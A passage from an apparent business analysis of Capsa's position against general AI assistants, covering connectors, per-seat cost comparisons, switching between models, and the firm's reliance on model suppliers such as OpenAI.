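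Capsa could make its index available inside Claude and ChatGPT through a connector, as Carta and Chronograph have done with their data. Employees could then search old deals without learning another program. But they would spend their day in a competitor's product, and Capsa's own workflows would matter less. Capsa would become one of several data suppliers rather than the operating system it aims to be. Press reports of the funding round don't mention such a connector.

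### Price, choice of models and dependence on suppliers

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all charged $30 per user per month for their business assistants when OpenAI introduced company knowledge, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches ‘Company Knowledge’ for ChatGPT*. A fund with 200 employees would pay $72,000 a year, or $360 per person. Capsa doesn't publish its prices, but a seven-figure contract with Rowspace would cost the same fund at least $1 million, or $5,000 per person.

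The specialised product costs $4,640 more per person per year than the general assistant. At $134 an hour, it would have to save each employee about 35 more hours a year to cover the difference. That is 7% of the 500 hours that Capsa says investment professionals lose, so a high price could be reasonable if its software works better. The calculation assumes that all 200 people use it. If only 50 do, each of them would have to save about 139 extra hours. Heavy use of agents could push the cost of a general assistant well above its basic subscription.

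Capsa also has some advantage because it can switch between models, while Claude uses only Anthropic's models and ChatGPT only OpenAI's. But Charlesbank gets some of the same benefit by subscribing to more than one assistant, and firms that build their own tools can also switch models.

But this arrangement means Capsa buys an essential part of its product from competitors. If a fund pays Capsa $100 and Capsa spends $30 of it on models, a 50% rise in model prices would leave Capsa with $55 for everything else instead of $70. A model maker selling its own finance product pays only what it costs to run the model. It could also keep its newest model out of other companies' products for a few months, or change the terms for using it.

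OpenAI has given no sign of wanting to shut out specialists. In its September announcement, it wrote that the industry would need a range of solutions and invited developers to build specialised applications on its models. It also earns money whenever those applications use them. Capsa can limit the risk by keeping its software compatible with at least two commercial suppliers and an open-source model, and by testing the alternatives on each workflow before it needs them.
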